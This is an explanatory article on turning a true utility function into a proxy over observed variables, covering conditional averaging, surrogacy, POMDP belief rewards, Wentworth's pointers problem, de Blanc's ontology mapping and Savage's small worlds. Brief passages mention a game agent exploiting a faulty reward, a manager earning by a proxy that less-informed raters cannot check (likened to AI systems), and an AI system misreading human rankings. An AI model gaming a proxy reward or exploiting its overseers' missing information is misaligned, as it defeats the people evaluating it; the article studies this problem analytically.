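# Reducing a true utility function to a proxy objective over observed variables

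## The problem and the basic concepts

An objective function, which decision theorists call a utility function, assigns a number to every possible outcome so that a person or a machine can compare outcomes and choose actions that lead to better ones. People who write one down rarely manage to include everything they care about, because they can't measure some of it, or not for years, and some is too complicated to spell out. They instead optimise a proxy, which is an objective over the variables they can measure. One natural way to get a proxy is to average the full objective over the variables left out, using probabilities for the values they might take. Whether this works depends a good deal on where the probabilities come from.

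Suppose someone who wants to be healthy buys a step counter. Her health depends on her sleep, arteries, diet and much else, but the counter only measures steps. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth lists this case alongside test scores as a proxy for education and citation counts as a proxy for good research. According to Neth, many of the features that matter are hard or impossible to measure, so people pick a few that are easy to measure. A daily step target is reasonable if people who walk more tend to be healthier, but she can also raise the count by shaking her wrist.

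Designers of AI systems face much the same problem when they write a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes a game-playing agent that outscored human players by 20 percent on average by behaving in ways its designers had not wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly.

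Better instruments would not fully solve the problem. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI system could learn human values, points out that people care about things they will never observe, even in hindsight. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. She wants that person to be happy, not just to believe it, so her utility has to depend on the actual state of the world and not on her estimate of it. The essay also notes that people may value things that do not exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. Averaging over unobserved variables cannot handle this case, because there is no variable to average over.

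### Utility, proxy and policy

X denotes the *observed variables*, which the proxy may depend on, and Y denotes the *unobserved variables*, which affect how good the outcome is but are not inputs to the proxy. Lowercase x and y denote particular values. A variable can be recorded and still count as unobserved. For example, if a clinic records blood pressure but its target counts only appointments, blood pressure belongs to Y.

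The *true utility function* U(X, Y) scores outcomes by everything that matters, including both observed variables X and unobserved variables Y. The score doesn't depend on which action produced the outcome, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats reward the same way. Someone who cares how an outcome came about can include that in Y.

A *proxy* is an objective V(X) that someone optimises in place of U(X, Y), and a *reduction* is any rule that turns U into V. Neth distinguishes subset proxies, which keep only some of the variables that matter, from correlated proxies, where the measured variable has no value of its own but is correlated with something that does. Step counts are probably a mix of the two. The notation covers both cases because U need not depend on X.

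A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing an action based on what the decision-maker has seen. "Walk home unless it rains" is a policy. Because an action seldom determines the outcome, a policy has an *expected utility*, which is the average utility of the outcomes it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities under the policy.

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U(X,Y)] = \sum_{x,y} U(x,y)\,p(x,y \mid \pi)$$

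*Utility loss* is the price of optimising the wrong thing: the expected true utility of the best available policy, minus that of the policy the proxy selects. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest expected V, then

$$\text{utility loss} = \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U(X,Y)] - \mathbb{E}^{\hat\pi}[U(X,Y)].$$

For a model without uncertainty, Neth calls this difference "ideal proxy loss". He also defines an "actual proxy loss", which compares the proxy's choice with the status quo. Someone who follows a step target can become healthier than she was but remain much less healthy than she could have been. So a positive utility loss is a reason to drop a proxy only if it outweighs the burden of finding and maximising the true utility.

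A reduction is *exact* if its proxy ranks the available policies as true utility does, in which case the utility loss is zero. *ARCANE* (2025), a framework for aligning groups of AI agents, requires only that the proxy rank the possible outputs as true utility does, and concludes that optimising it yields the same best policy. This is correct when each action determines the outcome, and *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) likewise treats a ranking of outcomes as enough for deterministic problems, but it can fail under uncertainty. Suppose three outcomes have true utilities of 0, 6 and 10, and the proxy is the square of true utility, which gives 0, 36 and 100. The proxy ranks the outcomes correctly but wrongly favours an even gamble between the worst and the best over getting the middle one for certain. The gamble has an expected true utility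 of 5, less than the middle outcome's 6, but an expected proxy value of 50, more than the middle outcome's 36.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference data does not show that the policy that maximises the proxy also maximises the target. The correlation describes outcomes as they happened to occur, not the outcomes each policy would bring about, which determine its expected utility.

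### Integrating out the unobserved variables

A *conditional expectation* is an average over the cases that share some known value: the average health of people who walk 8,000 steps a day, say, as opposed to people at large. *Integrating out* Y means replacing U by its conditional expectation given X. For each x, go through the possible values of y, weight U(x, y) by the probability of y among cases with that x, and add:

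$$V(x) = \sum_{y} U(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)$$

If y varies continuously, an integral takes the place of the sum:

$$V(x) = \int U(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)\,dy$$

Statisticians use the same operation to explain a computer model's predictions. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) presents it as a way to determine what a function's output should be when only some of its inputs are known.

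V combines a value judgement, U, with a factual claim, p(y | x). If the facts change, V becomes outdated even if the values stay the same. This dependence on facts distinguishes an integrated-out proxy from some others in the literature. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, for instance, assumes that for a given true reward the proxy is statistically independent of the environment, which is not true of a proxy built from data on the environment.

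People seem to be bad at doing this calculation in their heads. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987), each participant assessed pollution controls twice, once by their cost and the resulting illness, and once by their cost and the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. In the second task, almost all participants gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory prescribes, and in a simulated policy decision this excess weight substantially reduced expected utility. The best-fitting explanation was that participants relied on how important the different objectives seemed to them in general, without working out how much cost to trade for a given change in emissions.

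One remedy is to separate predictions from preferences. In *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, a decision-maker first predicts from the given attributes how well each option does on her real objectives, then applies her preferences over those objectives. In simulations, this produced less error than weighting the attributes directly, except when there were few attributes and objectives. These results support the logic of the method more than people's ability to carry it out.

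### The factory example

Suppose the owner of a factory can observe its output but not its safety. High output adds 10 to the owner's utility and low output adds 0. An unsafe factory lowers utility by 20, whatever its output. The past data come only from factories that added machinery. Some reached high output and some stayed low, and 10% of the factories at each level were unsafe.

| Output | U if safe | U if unsafe | Share unsafe | V |
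|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | −10 | 10% | 8 |
| Low | 0 | −20 | 10% | −2 |

The last column is the formula at work:

$$V(\text{high}) = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 8$$

$$V(\text{low}) = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -2$$

An owner who optimises V chooses high output. If 10% is the right figure for her own plant, high output also maximises her true utility, and a proxy that led her to choose low output would have a utility loss of 8 − (−2) = 10.

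### Conditional and marginal averages

There is a tempting shortcut, which is to weight by the *marginal* distribution p(y), the overall frequency of y regardless of x:

$$V_{\text{marginal}}(x) = \sum_{y} U(x,y)\,p(y)$$

In the factory, the marginal and conditional averages agree because the unsafe share is the same at both levels of output, so p(y | x) equals p(y). The choice between them matters when output and safety are related. Suppose half the plants had high output and 18% of those were unsafe, compared with 2% of the low-output plants. The overall unsafe share would still be 10%, so the marginal average would still give 8 for high output and −2 for low output, while the conditional average would give 6.4 and −0.4. The marginal average makes high output look better than it is because it applies the overall unsafe share at both output levels.

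The gap between the conditional and marginal averages can be much wider than that. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* uses the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 1)·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Averaging over x₂ conditionally on x₁ gives (x₁ + 1)·x₁, which is 2 at x₁ = 1. Averaging marginally gives 0 everywhere, because x₂ has mean 0. The marginal average at x₁ = 1 includes pairs such as (1, −1), which never occur. The same chapter gives an everyday example of an unrealistic combination, an apartment with five rooms and 20 square metres.

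So far the marginal average looks like a plain mistake. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that for their own problem it is the right one. They want to know how much each input of a prediction program contributed to its output, and their argument turns on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Observing that a variable has the value x is evidence about every other variable that shares a cause with it. Setting the variable to x by hand breaks that link, and the other variables keep the distribution they had before. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes do(X = x) for setting X to x, this gives

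$$\mathbb{E}[U(X,Y) \mid do(X=x)] = \sum_{y} U(x,y)\,p(y)$$

whenever setting X has no effect on Y.

The two-variable example carries over to the step counter. Suppose steps are high or low, health is good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and only health matters. Each value occurs half the time, and in past data high steps always occur with good health and low steps with bad health. The conditional average then gives V(high) = 1 and V(low) = 0, while the marginal average gives ½ for both and is therefore useless as a proxy. The conditional figure is correct for a doctor reading a new patient's counter. But if a patient shakes her wrist to raise the count, the correct figure is ½, because shaking does nothing for her health.

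*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) offers a rule of thumb: use marginal averaging to explain a model and conditional averaging to explore relationships in the data. This doesn't settle which to use for an objective that someone is going to optimise. Janzing and colleagues can set a program's inputs one at a time, even when the corresponding quantities are closely related in the world. A factory owner can't set output directly. She has to do something to raise it, and what she does may change safety as well. She therefore needs the distribution of Y under the policies open to her. She can use the conditional distribution p(y | x) from past data, and the reduction can even be exact, if those data still apply to her case and *surrogacy* holds. Surrogacy means that once the observed variables are known, the action gives no further information about the unobserved outcome. Raising a step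 count by shaking one's wrist violates this condition, but raising it by walking may not.

### Other reductions, and what to ask of each

A designer can also remove Y without integrating it out. She can ignore it and score the factory by output alone, which gives 10 for high output and 0 for low. She can fix it at a reference value, such as by treating every plant as safe. Or she can assume its worst value, which gives −10 for high output and −20 for low. All three methods rank high output above low, as averaging does, but only because being unsafe lowers utility by the same amount at either output level.

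It helps to ask which distribution over Y a reduction uses (or what it uses instead), who supplies that distribution, and whether it still holds once someone optimises the proxy. On the last question, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires that a proxy be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. In the factory example, the distribution is "10% unsafe at either level", taken from the records of past plants, all of which had added machinery. An owner who reaches high output by taking the guards off her existing machines cannot estimate her risk from those records.

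## Averaging over hidden variables without changing any choice

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an agent who never runs into the factory owner's trouble with old records. Her utility depends on variables she will never observe, but Wentworth argues that she can average them all out and still make exactly the same choices. For this to work, her proxy has to include everything she sees and does.

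Wentworth considers a simplified person who models the world as a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. She picks the actions with the highest expected utility according to that model. Very little in the model is raw sense data. She infers trees, cars and other people from what she sees and hears, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Wentworth calls these unobserved, inferred quantities *latent variables*, and the person's utility is mostly a function of them.

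### Splitting the average in two

Let O stand for everything the agent observes from start to finish, A for everything she does, and Y for the hidden rest. The observed variables X are then O and A together, which make up a complete record of her side of the story. Write $p^{\pi}$ for probabilities under a policy π. The probability of a record together with some hidden values is the probability of the record, times the probability of the hidden values given the record:

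$$p^{\pi}(o,a,y) = p^{\pi}(o,a)\,p^{\pi}(y \mid o,a).$$

Put this into the formula for expected utility and collect the terms that share a record:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] = \sum_{o,a} p^{\pi}(o,a)\left[\sum_{y} U(o,a,y)\,p^{\pi}(y \mid o,a)\right].$$

The bracketed term is the average utility of all cases with that record. By the law of iterated expectations, averaging these group averages, each weighted by the share of cases in its group, gives the overall average. A school can compute its mean exam mark in the same way, from class means weighted by class size.

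So far this is true of any policy and any variables. The difficulty is that the bracket still contains π. If two policies led to different hidden values behind the same record, each would need its own proxy, and there would be no single objective to optimise. But suppose $p^{\pi}(y \mid o,a)$ is the same for every policy. Then the bracket is one fixed function,

$$V(o,a) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid o,a] = \sum_{y} U(o,a,y)\,p(y \mid o,a),$$

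and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V]$ for every π.

V gives each policy the same number as U, which is more than exactness requires, since exactness needs only the same ranking. The agent therefore has the same best policy under either, whichever policies are available. She also has no reason to change her mind after seeing part of the record, because she then compares her options by averaging over the ways the rest could go, and those averages are also the same under U and V.

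### Why the policy cancels

Everything now rests on $p^{\pi}(y \mid o,a)$ being the same for every policy. To see when it is, follow the story one step at a time. At step t the world produces some hidden values $y_t$ and an observation $o_t$, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent then picks an action $a_t$. She can base it on her observations up to that point and on her own earlier actions, but on nothing else. The probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

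$$p^{\pi}(o,a,y) = \underbrace{\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t},a_{1:t-1})}_{G_{\pi}(o,a)} \times \underbrace{\prod_{t}p(y_t,o_t \mid y_{1:t-1},o_{1:t-1},a_{1:t-1})}_{W(o,a,y)}$$

The agent's choices make up the factor G and the world's responses make up W. (The world moves last, so W has one more term than G.) The policy appears only in G, and y appears only in W. To get the distribution of y given the record, divide by the total over all the hidden values that could lie behind that record:

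$$p^{\pi}(y \mid o,a) = \frac{G_{\pi}(o,a)\,W(o,a,y)}{\sum_{y'}G_{\pi}(o,a)\,W(o,a,y')} = \frac{W(o,a,y)}{\sum_{y'}W(o,a,y')}$$

Because G does not depend on y′, it factors out of the sum and cancels, leaving an expression without π. If a policy never produces some record, the ratio is zero over zero, but that record adds nothing to the policy's expected utility.

The cancellation also removes, for this agent, the difference between observing a value and setting it, which Janzing and colleagues insisted on. In general, an owner's decision to cut maintenance is evidence about her plant, because she may have had unrecorded reasons for it. An agent who acts only on recorded observations has no such reasons, so an onlooker who knows what she had seen when she acted learns nothing more from her action about the hidden state she started from.

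Control engineers rely on the same fact. Malikopoulos (2022), in *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, considers a controller that chooses each action from the history of its observations and past actions. The probability distribution of the hidden state given that history, which he calls the *information state*, depends on the actions the controller took but not on the strategy used to choose them. He derives this from results about the separate factors in W. For example, once the state of his model is known, the probability of its next output is the same under every strategy. He suggests using this for a junction without traffic lights, where engineers could work out in advance how automated cars should cross, using a simplified model of the cars, and learn the information state later while the real cars are driving.

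### Leaving out the action

The proof fails if the proxy leaves out the action. The distribution of y given the observations alone is

$$p^{\pi}(y \mid o) = \frac{\sum_{a}G_{\pi}(o,a)\,W(o,a,y)}{\sum_{a,y'}G_{\pi}(o,a)\,W(o,a,y')},$$

and G is now inside a sum over actions, so it no longer cancels. Different policies mix the actions in different proportions, and the same observation then means different things.

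In the factory example, suppose the owner can either add machinery or cut maintenance. Adding machinery gives high output with probability 0.6 and an unsafe plant with probability 0.1. Cutting maintenance gives high output with probability 0.9 and an unsafe plant with probability 0.6. For a given action, safety is independent of output. High output is worth 10 and an unsafe plant costs 20, so the true expected utilities are

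$$\text{add machinery: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 4$$

$$\text{cut maintenance: } 0.9 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 20 = -3$$

The proxy from the old records depends only on output and gives 8 for high and −2 for low. Its expected values are

$$\text{add machinery: } 0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 4$$

$$\text{cut maintenance: } 0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 7$$

The proxy is accurate for adding machinery because its records came from plants that added machinery. It is off by 10 for cutting maintenance, and an owner who follows it loses 4 − (−3) = 7.

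A proxy over both output and action fixes this. If the owner added machinery, the values are 8 and −2 as before. If she cut maintenance, 60% of plants are unsafe at either output level, so high output is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2 and low output is worth 0.6 × (−20) = −12. The expected value of cutting maintenance is then 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−12) = −3, which is the true figure, and the expected value of adding machinery is still 4.

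It may look as though the trouble was only that the records were one-sided, and that an output-only proxy would do if its data covered both actions. In this example no such data exist:

| Plants in the records | Unsafe at high output | Unsafe at low output | V(high) | V(low) | Score for adding machinery | Score for cutting maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All added machinery | 10% | 10% | 8 | −2 | 4 | 7 |
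| Half did each | 40% | 20% | 2 | −4 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| All cut maintenance | 60% | 60% | −2 | −12 | −6 | −3 |

Cutting maintenance scores higher whatever the mix, because a proxy that depends only on output gives the higher score to whichever action makes the better output level more likely. The ranking would reverse only if V(low) exceeded V(high), which would require the unsafe share to differ by more than 50 percentage points between the two levels. The difference can't be that large, because the unsafe share always lies between 10% and 60%. With more records of the same kind, the owner would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. The owner can safely leave the action out only where surrogacy holds. It doesn't hold here, because two plants with the same output differ in safety depending on how they reached it.

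### Acting on more than the proxy includes

Recording the action is not enough if whoever optimises the proxy knows something the proxy leaves out. Their policy then depends on part of y, so G also depends on that part and cannot be moved outside the sum over hidden values.

Suppose half of all plants are worn and half are sound. Adding machinery is always safe in a sound plant but makes a worn plant unsafe 20% of the time, so the overall chance that it makes a plant unsafe is still 10%. The owner can also leave a plant alone, which is always safe and gives high output 30% of the time, for a utility of 3. She cannot tell worn plants from sound ones, but she hires a manager who can, and she pays him according to the proxy over output and action.

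By that proxy, adding machinery is worth 4 and leaving the plant alone is worth 3, whatever the plant's condition. A manager who wants his bonus adds machinery everywhere, for a true expected utility of 4. He could have done better by adding machinery only to the sound plants, where it is worth 6. The true expected utility of this policy is ½ × 6 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, but the proxy puts it at ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5 because it includes a 10% risk that the policy avoids. People who rate an AI system's work from less information than the system had are in a similar position to this owner.

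She can restore the exact reduction by recording the manager's inspection results and using them as an input to the proxy. She then averages over safety separately for worn and sound plants, and the manager earns most by doing what she would want. If he keeps the results to himself, averaging more carefully won't help her, because only he has the missing information.

### Rewards averaged over beliefs

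Researchers used this kind of averaging long before Wentworth, in the theory of *partially observable Markov decision processes*. In such a process, the world is in some hidden state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent then receives an observation that may reveal the new state only partially.

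Acting on the latest observation alone is a poor strategy, since many places look alike. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) have the agent keep a *belief state* b instead, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. After an action a and an observation o, she updates it to

$$b'(s') = \frac{p(o \mid s',a)\sum_{s}p(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{p(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The agent's policy appears nowhere in this formula, which is the cancellation at work in a single step.

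In one example, four squares lie in a row, with a goal at the third. The other three look identical, and the agent is equally likely to start on any of them. She tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends her west. If there is no square in that direction, she stays put. If she does not see the goal after one move, her probabilities of being on squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If she still does not see it after a second move east, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. She now has good reason to think she is at the eastern end, although no observation has distinguished these three squares.

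The reward for a belief state is the average over the states she might be in:

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_{s}b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

If standing on the fourth square gave a reward of 1 and the others gave nothing, her expected reward would now be 0.736. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the agent appears to earn rewards merely for believing that she is in a good state, but they answer that she does not choose her beliefs. The update rule produces them from a correct model of the world, so they match the true probabilities and ρ is her true expected reward. This result fails if the model is wrong. A factory owner who wrongly believed that cutting maintenance left the risk at 10% would calculate the average correctly from that figure and get 7.

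The belief state also makes the proxy much smaller. The full record grows with every step, but the belief state contains all of its information about the current hidden state. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) calls a summary sufficient if it gives the same probabilities for the hidden state as the full record, and cites Astrom (1965) for the result that belief states are sufficient. The method is still standard. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) uses the same averaged reward to turn a partially observable problem into a fully observable one.

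An agent who maximises averaged rewards still has a reason to gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the value of acting optimally tends to be lower in the middle of the range of beliefs, where the agent is unsure and cannot fit her actions to the circumstances. She may therefore give up some reward to ask for directions. The factory owner would likewise pay up to 0.5 for an inspection that told worn plants from sound ones, because the policy it makes possible is worth 0.5 more.

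Every utility over hidden states gives an objective over beliefs, but going in the other direction is not always possible. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) considers decision problems with any objective over beliefs, and points out that some of them could not yield the optimal policy for any problem with hidden states. In an averaged reward, doubling the probability of a state doubles what that state contributes. An objective that rewarded the agent for being certain, no matter of what, would not have this property. Someone who writes down an objective over beliefs directly may therefore not be describing a concern for the world at all.

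### What behaviour cannot reveal

If U and V lead to the same choices, nobody can tell from those choices which one the agent has. For example, one factory owner might care about her workers' safety, while another is indifferent to it but receives a bonus of 8, −2, −2 or −12, depending on his output and the action he took. Both add machinery, and they would still make the same choices as each other if the price of machinery rose or a new machine changed the odds of high output, as long as the risks of each action stayed the same.

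If someone installed a gauge that measured safety directly, the first owner would act on the reading and the second would ignore it. So the equivalence holds for a fixed set of observations and fixed beliefs about the hidden variables, and a new instrument can break it. Someone who has only watched the two owners without the gauge cannot predict which of them will use it.

Measuring some hidden variables would not help an agent choose. *The Pointers Problem* mentions people whom the agent will never meet and whose happiness her choices will never noticeably affect. Suppose her utility is a sum with one term for each person's happiness. The terms for those people add the same amount to the expected utility of every policy, so they cancel when she compares policies, and she makes the same choices however much she cares about these people. She does not need to know that they exist, since to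 choose well she only has to work out how utility changes with the variables her actions affect.

This problem is separate from human irrationality, which also makes it hard to infer values from behaviour. Abram Demski discusses both in a 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. He cites Stuart Armstrong's result that, when people may be irrational, even a preference for simple explanations of their behaviour will not identify the right values and can easily select their exact opposite. Wentworth's agent is rational, but her utility is still underdetermined. Theorems that recover a utility function from choices, such as Savage's, require far more choices than anyone ever makes. Demski notes that Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including many that make no sense.

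The agent does equally well with U or V, but the difference matters to anyone who learns V from her behaviour and then uses it with other information or other options. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI system that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a distant country that nothing in the pictures reveals, so she ranks it no lower than the same world without the genocide. The pictures of another world include news reports of mass graves, and she ranks that world low. The system may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. This conclusion describes her rankings accurately but is a horrifying guide to action.

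Wentworth also considers having the system describe its possible actions and letting the person rank them. An ideal reasoner with an accurate model could do this by computing her expected utility for each action. A real person lacks the computing power to predict the effects, and her model may be wrong. The action may also not fit into her model, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a medieval person's model.

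### Variables with no counterpart in the world

V(o, a) averages over the hidden variables in the agent's own model, using that model's probabilities. An AI system designed to help her may have a much better model, but combining her U with the system's probabilities may not work, because those probabilities may be about different variables. The happiness of ghosts is again the simplest example, because a system whose model contains no ghosts has no value to put into that part of her utility function.

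Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to find what, if anything, the latent variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another model. He thinks some have real counterparts. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about the next, whereas "ghost" probably refers to nothing. A helper who adopts the person's model also adopts its false predictions, but if the helper uses a different model, the inputs to the person's utility function may be undefined.

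Believing in ghosts need not prevent the averaging. A believer may still give some probability to there being no ghosts, and may have preferences about what to do in that case. Her hidden variables then include "there are no ghosts" as a possible value, and the average can be computed as usual. Demski grants this and changes the example to a person whose whole morality rests on keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy, including her reasons to be honest, to work hard and not to murder her relatives. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might keep the rules and drop the explanation, abandon whatever the ghosts had justified and live for pleasure and beauty, or sort through her values one at a time. She does not trust herself to react well, so she does not want anyone to treat her first reaction as her true preference. Her model does assign some utility to a world without ghosts, but she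 would not endorse that utility.

Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, while many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI system understood all of those links and had no variable called "depression". Its better understanding ought to help it relieve depression, but it would first have to work out what the people who wanted this were asking for, and convincing them that they were cured would not count.

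### Carrying a utility function to a new model

De Blanc (2011) had already proposed a way to do this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The paper considers an agent that replaces its model, or *ontology*, with a better one that lacks some of the things its goal mentions. In de Blanc's example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at some temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects.

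Such an agent could avoid the crisis if its utility depended only on what it perceives, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. V(o, a) has the same advantage because it depends only on observations and actions. But its values are calculated from the old model's probabilities for the hidden variables, and they would stay fixed as the agent's model improved. De Blanc rejects goals about perceptions for another reason. Designers care about changes in the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, one the agent may find ways to manipulate.

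His own method is to build a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map may be uncertain, so that φ(s₀ | s₁) is the probability that the new state s₁ corresponds to the old state s₀. The utility of a new state is then

$$U_{1}(s_1) = \sum_{s_0}U_0(s_0)\,\phi(s_0 \mid s_1).$$

This has the same form as integrating out Y, with the old model's states as the hidden variables, but the probabilities come from a different source. Nobody has data on how often a quantum state goes with a classical one, so de Blanc chooses φ by how well it makes the two models fit each other.

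He does this for models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, the matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and the matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He also introduces a map in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. If the maps are good, either model can stand in for the other: translate a state from the new model to the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate back, and the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. His description amounts to minimising

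$$\sum_{x}\left[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}),$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, which does not fit their dimensions or his own description.)

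He tried the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five squares. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and found several solutions. In the best one, the ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, the second square maps to the second, and the fourth maps to the third. The middle square maps to the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as one would hope.

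This case was easy because the agent could see the place it wanted to reach. If it had wanted to stand on the old third square, the same map would have given the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. That compromise is reasonable, but it is hard to say what would make it correct. De Blanc also observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true for the old corridor, where each square returns to itself with probability at least 0.85, but the middle square of the new corridor returns to itself with probability only 0.276.

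De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and says that it covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. Demski raises an objection that would still apply to a faster algorithm. There may be no good translation between two models, and in that case he would want the attempt to fail gracefully rather than settle for the best translation available. A procedure that minimises mismatch always returns a translation, however large the smallest mismatch is, even for a concept like ghosts that may have no counterpart in the other model.

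Demski also doubts that the person whose values are at stake has any reason to want a translation. She can ask instead that the AI system's estimate of depression track the truth as she understands it. The system doesn't have to agree with her, and she may come to trust its judgement over her own. Demski compares the system to a psychiatrist who also holds a doctorate in psychology and has won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. Most people would defer to such a psychiatrist about how depressed they were, even if they couldn't follow the theory. This standard handles ghosts better than de Blanc's does, because a person can judge that nothing would count as tracking ghosts. But it is much less definite, and Demski gives no formula for it.

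In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy objects to the assumption that a person has one fixed model that is simply wrong. People learn, so she would treat the model as a starting point that leaves much open. She proposes defining a person's utility on a deliberately incomplete model, which specifies what kinds of things exist but not exactly how they behave. Each detailed hypothesis about the world comes with its own map to the incomplete model, and the utility of a detailed state is the utility of the state it maps to. The formula is de Blanc's composition again, but nobody has to search for the best-fitting map afterward, because a hypothesis without a map that respects the incomplete model is not considered. The drawback is that the incomplete model can never change, so if it contains ghosts, every hypothesis has to include an account of what they are.

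A post from August 2026 on the open problems of AI alignment still links to Wentworth's essay. Kosoy's review also raises a puzzle. She thinks an AI system should take over both a person's utility function and their starting beliefs, but if the person already acts almost optimally by those beliefs, it is unclear how the system could do any better. Kosoy answers that the system has other sensors and other means of acting, including access to a computer. But under those conditions the cancellation fails for a proxy that includes only the person's own observations and actions, so the system would have to work from the person's utility over the hidden variables.

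## Small worlds and background risk in decision theory

In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first published in 1954) treats it as normal for a decision maker's model of the world to leave out a great deal. He calls a complete description of everything relevant a *state of the world*. Suppose the world is a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, and only one of them is brown. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of a smaller world that consists of that egg, but it fits 2¹¹ = 2,048 different states of the dozen. The smaller world ignores distinctions between states without ruling any of them out.

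Savage thinks that, in principle, a person has only one decision to make, how to live, and could settle it now with a policy for every contingency. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" as practical advice, since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People instead isolate a problem small enough to think through. Savage could not give general rules for isolating such problems and suspected there were none.

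### Prizes that are really gambles

His example is a man called Jones who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. Buying the convertible is a gamble over everything that might happen to Jones, even though the three options look like certain outcomes. The convertible is fragile, and its advantages outweigh this only if he gets the long holiday in a warm place that he is hoping for. He would rather have the cash if someone in his family fell ill, and he would rather have either car if prices rose sharply.

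In Savage's definition of a *small world*, each state groups together many states of the full, or *grand*, world, and each consequence is an act in the grand world. The utility of a small-world consequence is the expected utility of that act, which integrates out everything the small world omits using the agent's own probabilities.

### Right utilities, wrong probabilities

*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) summarises Savage's main theorem that if a person's preferences satisfy his postulates, they determine a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence, and the person prefers acts with higher expected utility. Savage asked whether an onlooker who inferred these probabilities and utilities from a person's choices within a small world would recover the ones that person has in the grand world. He found that the utilities always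 match but the probabilities may not.

Suppose Jones thinks there is a 50% chance that his holiday will happen. Owning the convertible is worth 3 to him if it does and 1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 2. Winning nothing is worth 0. A lottery ticket that wins the convertible if the holiday happens is then worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 to him, and one that wins it if the holiday falls through is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. An onlooker who assumes the convertible has a fixed value of 2 can explain these figures only by supposing that Jones gives the holiday a probability of 0.75.

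In general, let g and h be two prizes, with h the better one on average, and let B be an event in the small world. A ticket that pays h if B happens and g otherwise has the expected utility

$$\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}[h-g \mid B]\,P(B) = \mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}[h-g]\,Q(B),$$

where

$$Q(B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h-g \mid B]\,P(B)}{\mathbb{E}[h-g]}.$$

P is the person's real probability and Q is the one that fits her choices in the small world. Q overstates the probability of events in which winning the better prize matters more. Savage calls a small world that satisfies his postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*, and calls it a *microcosm* if Q also equals P.

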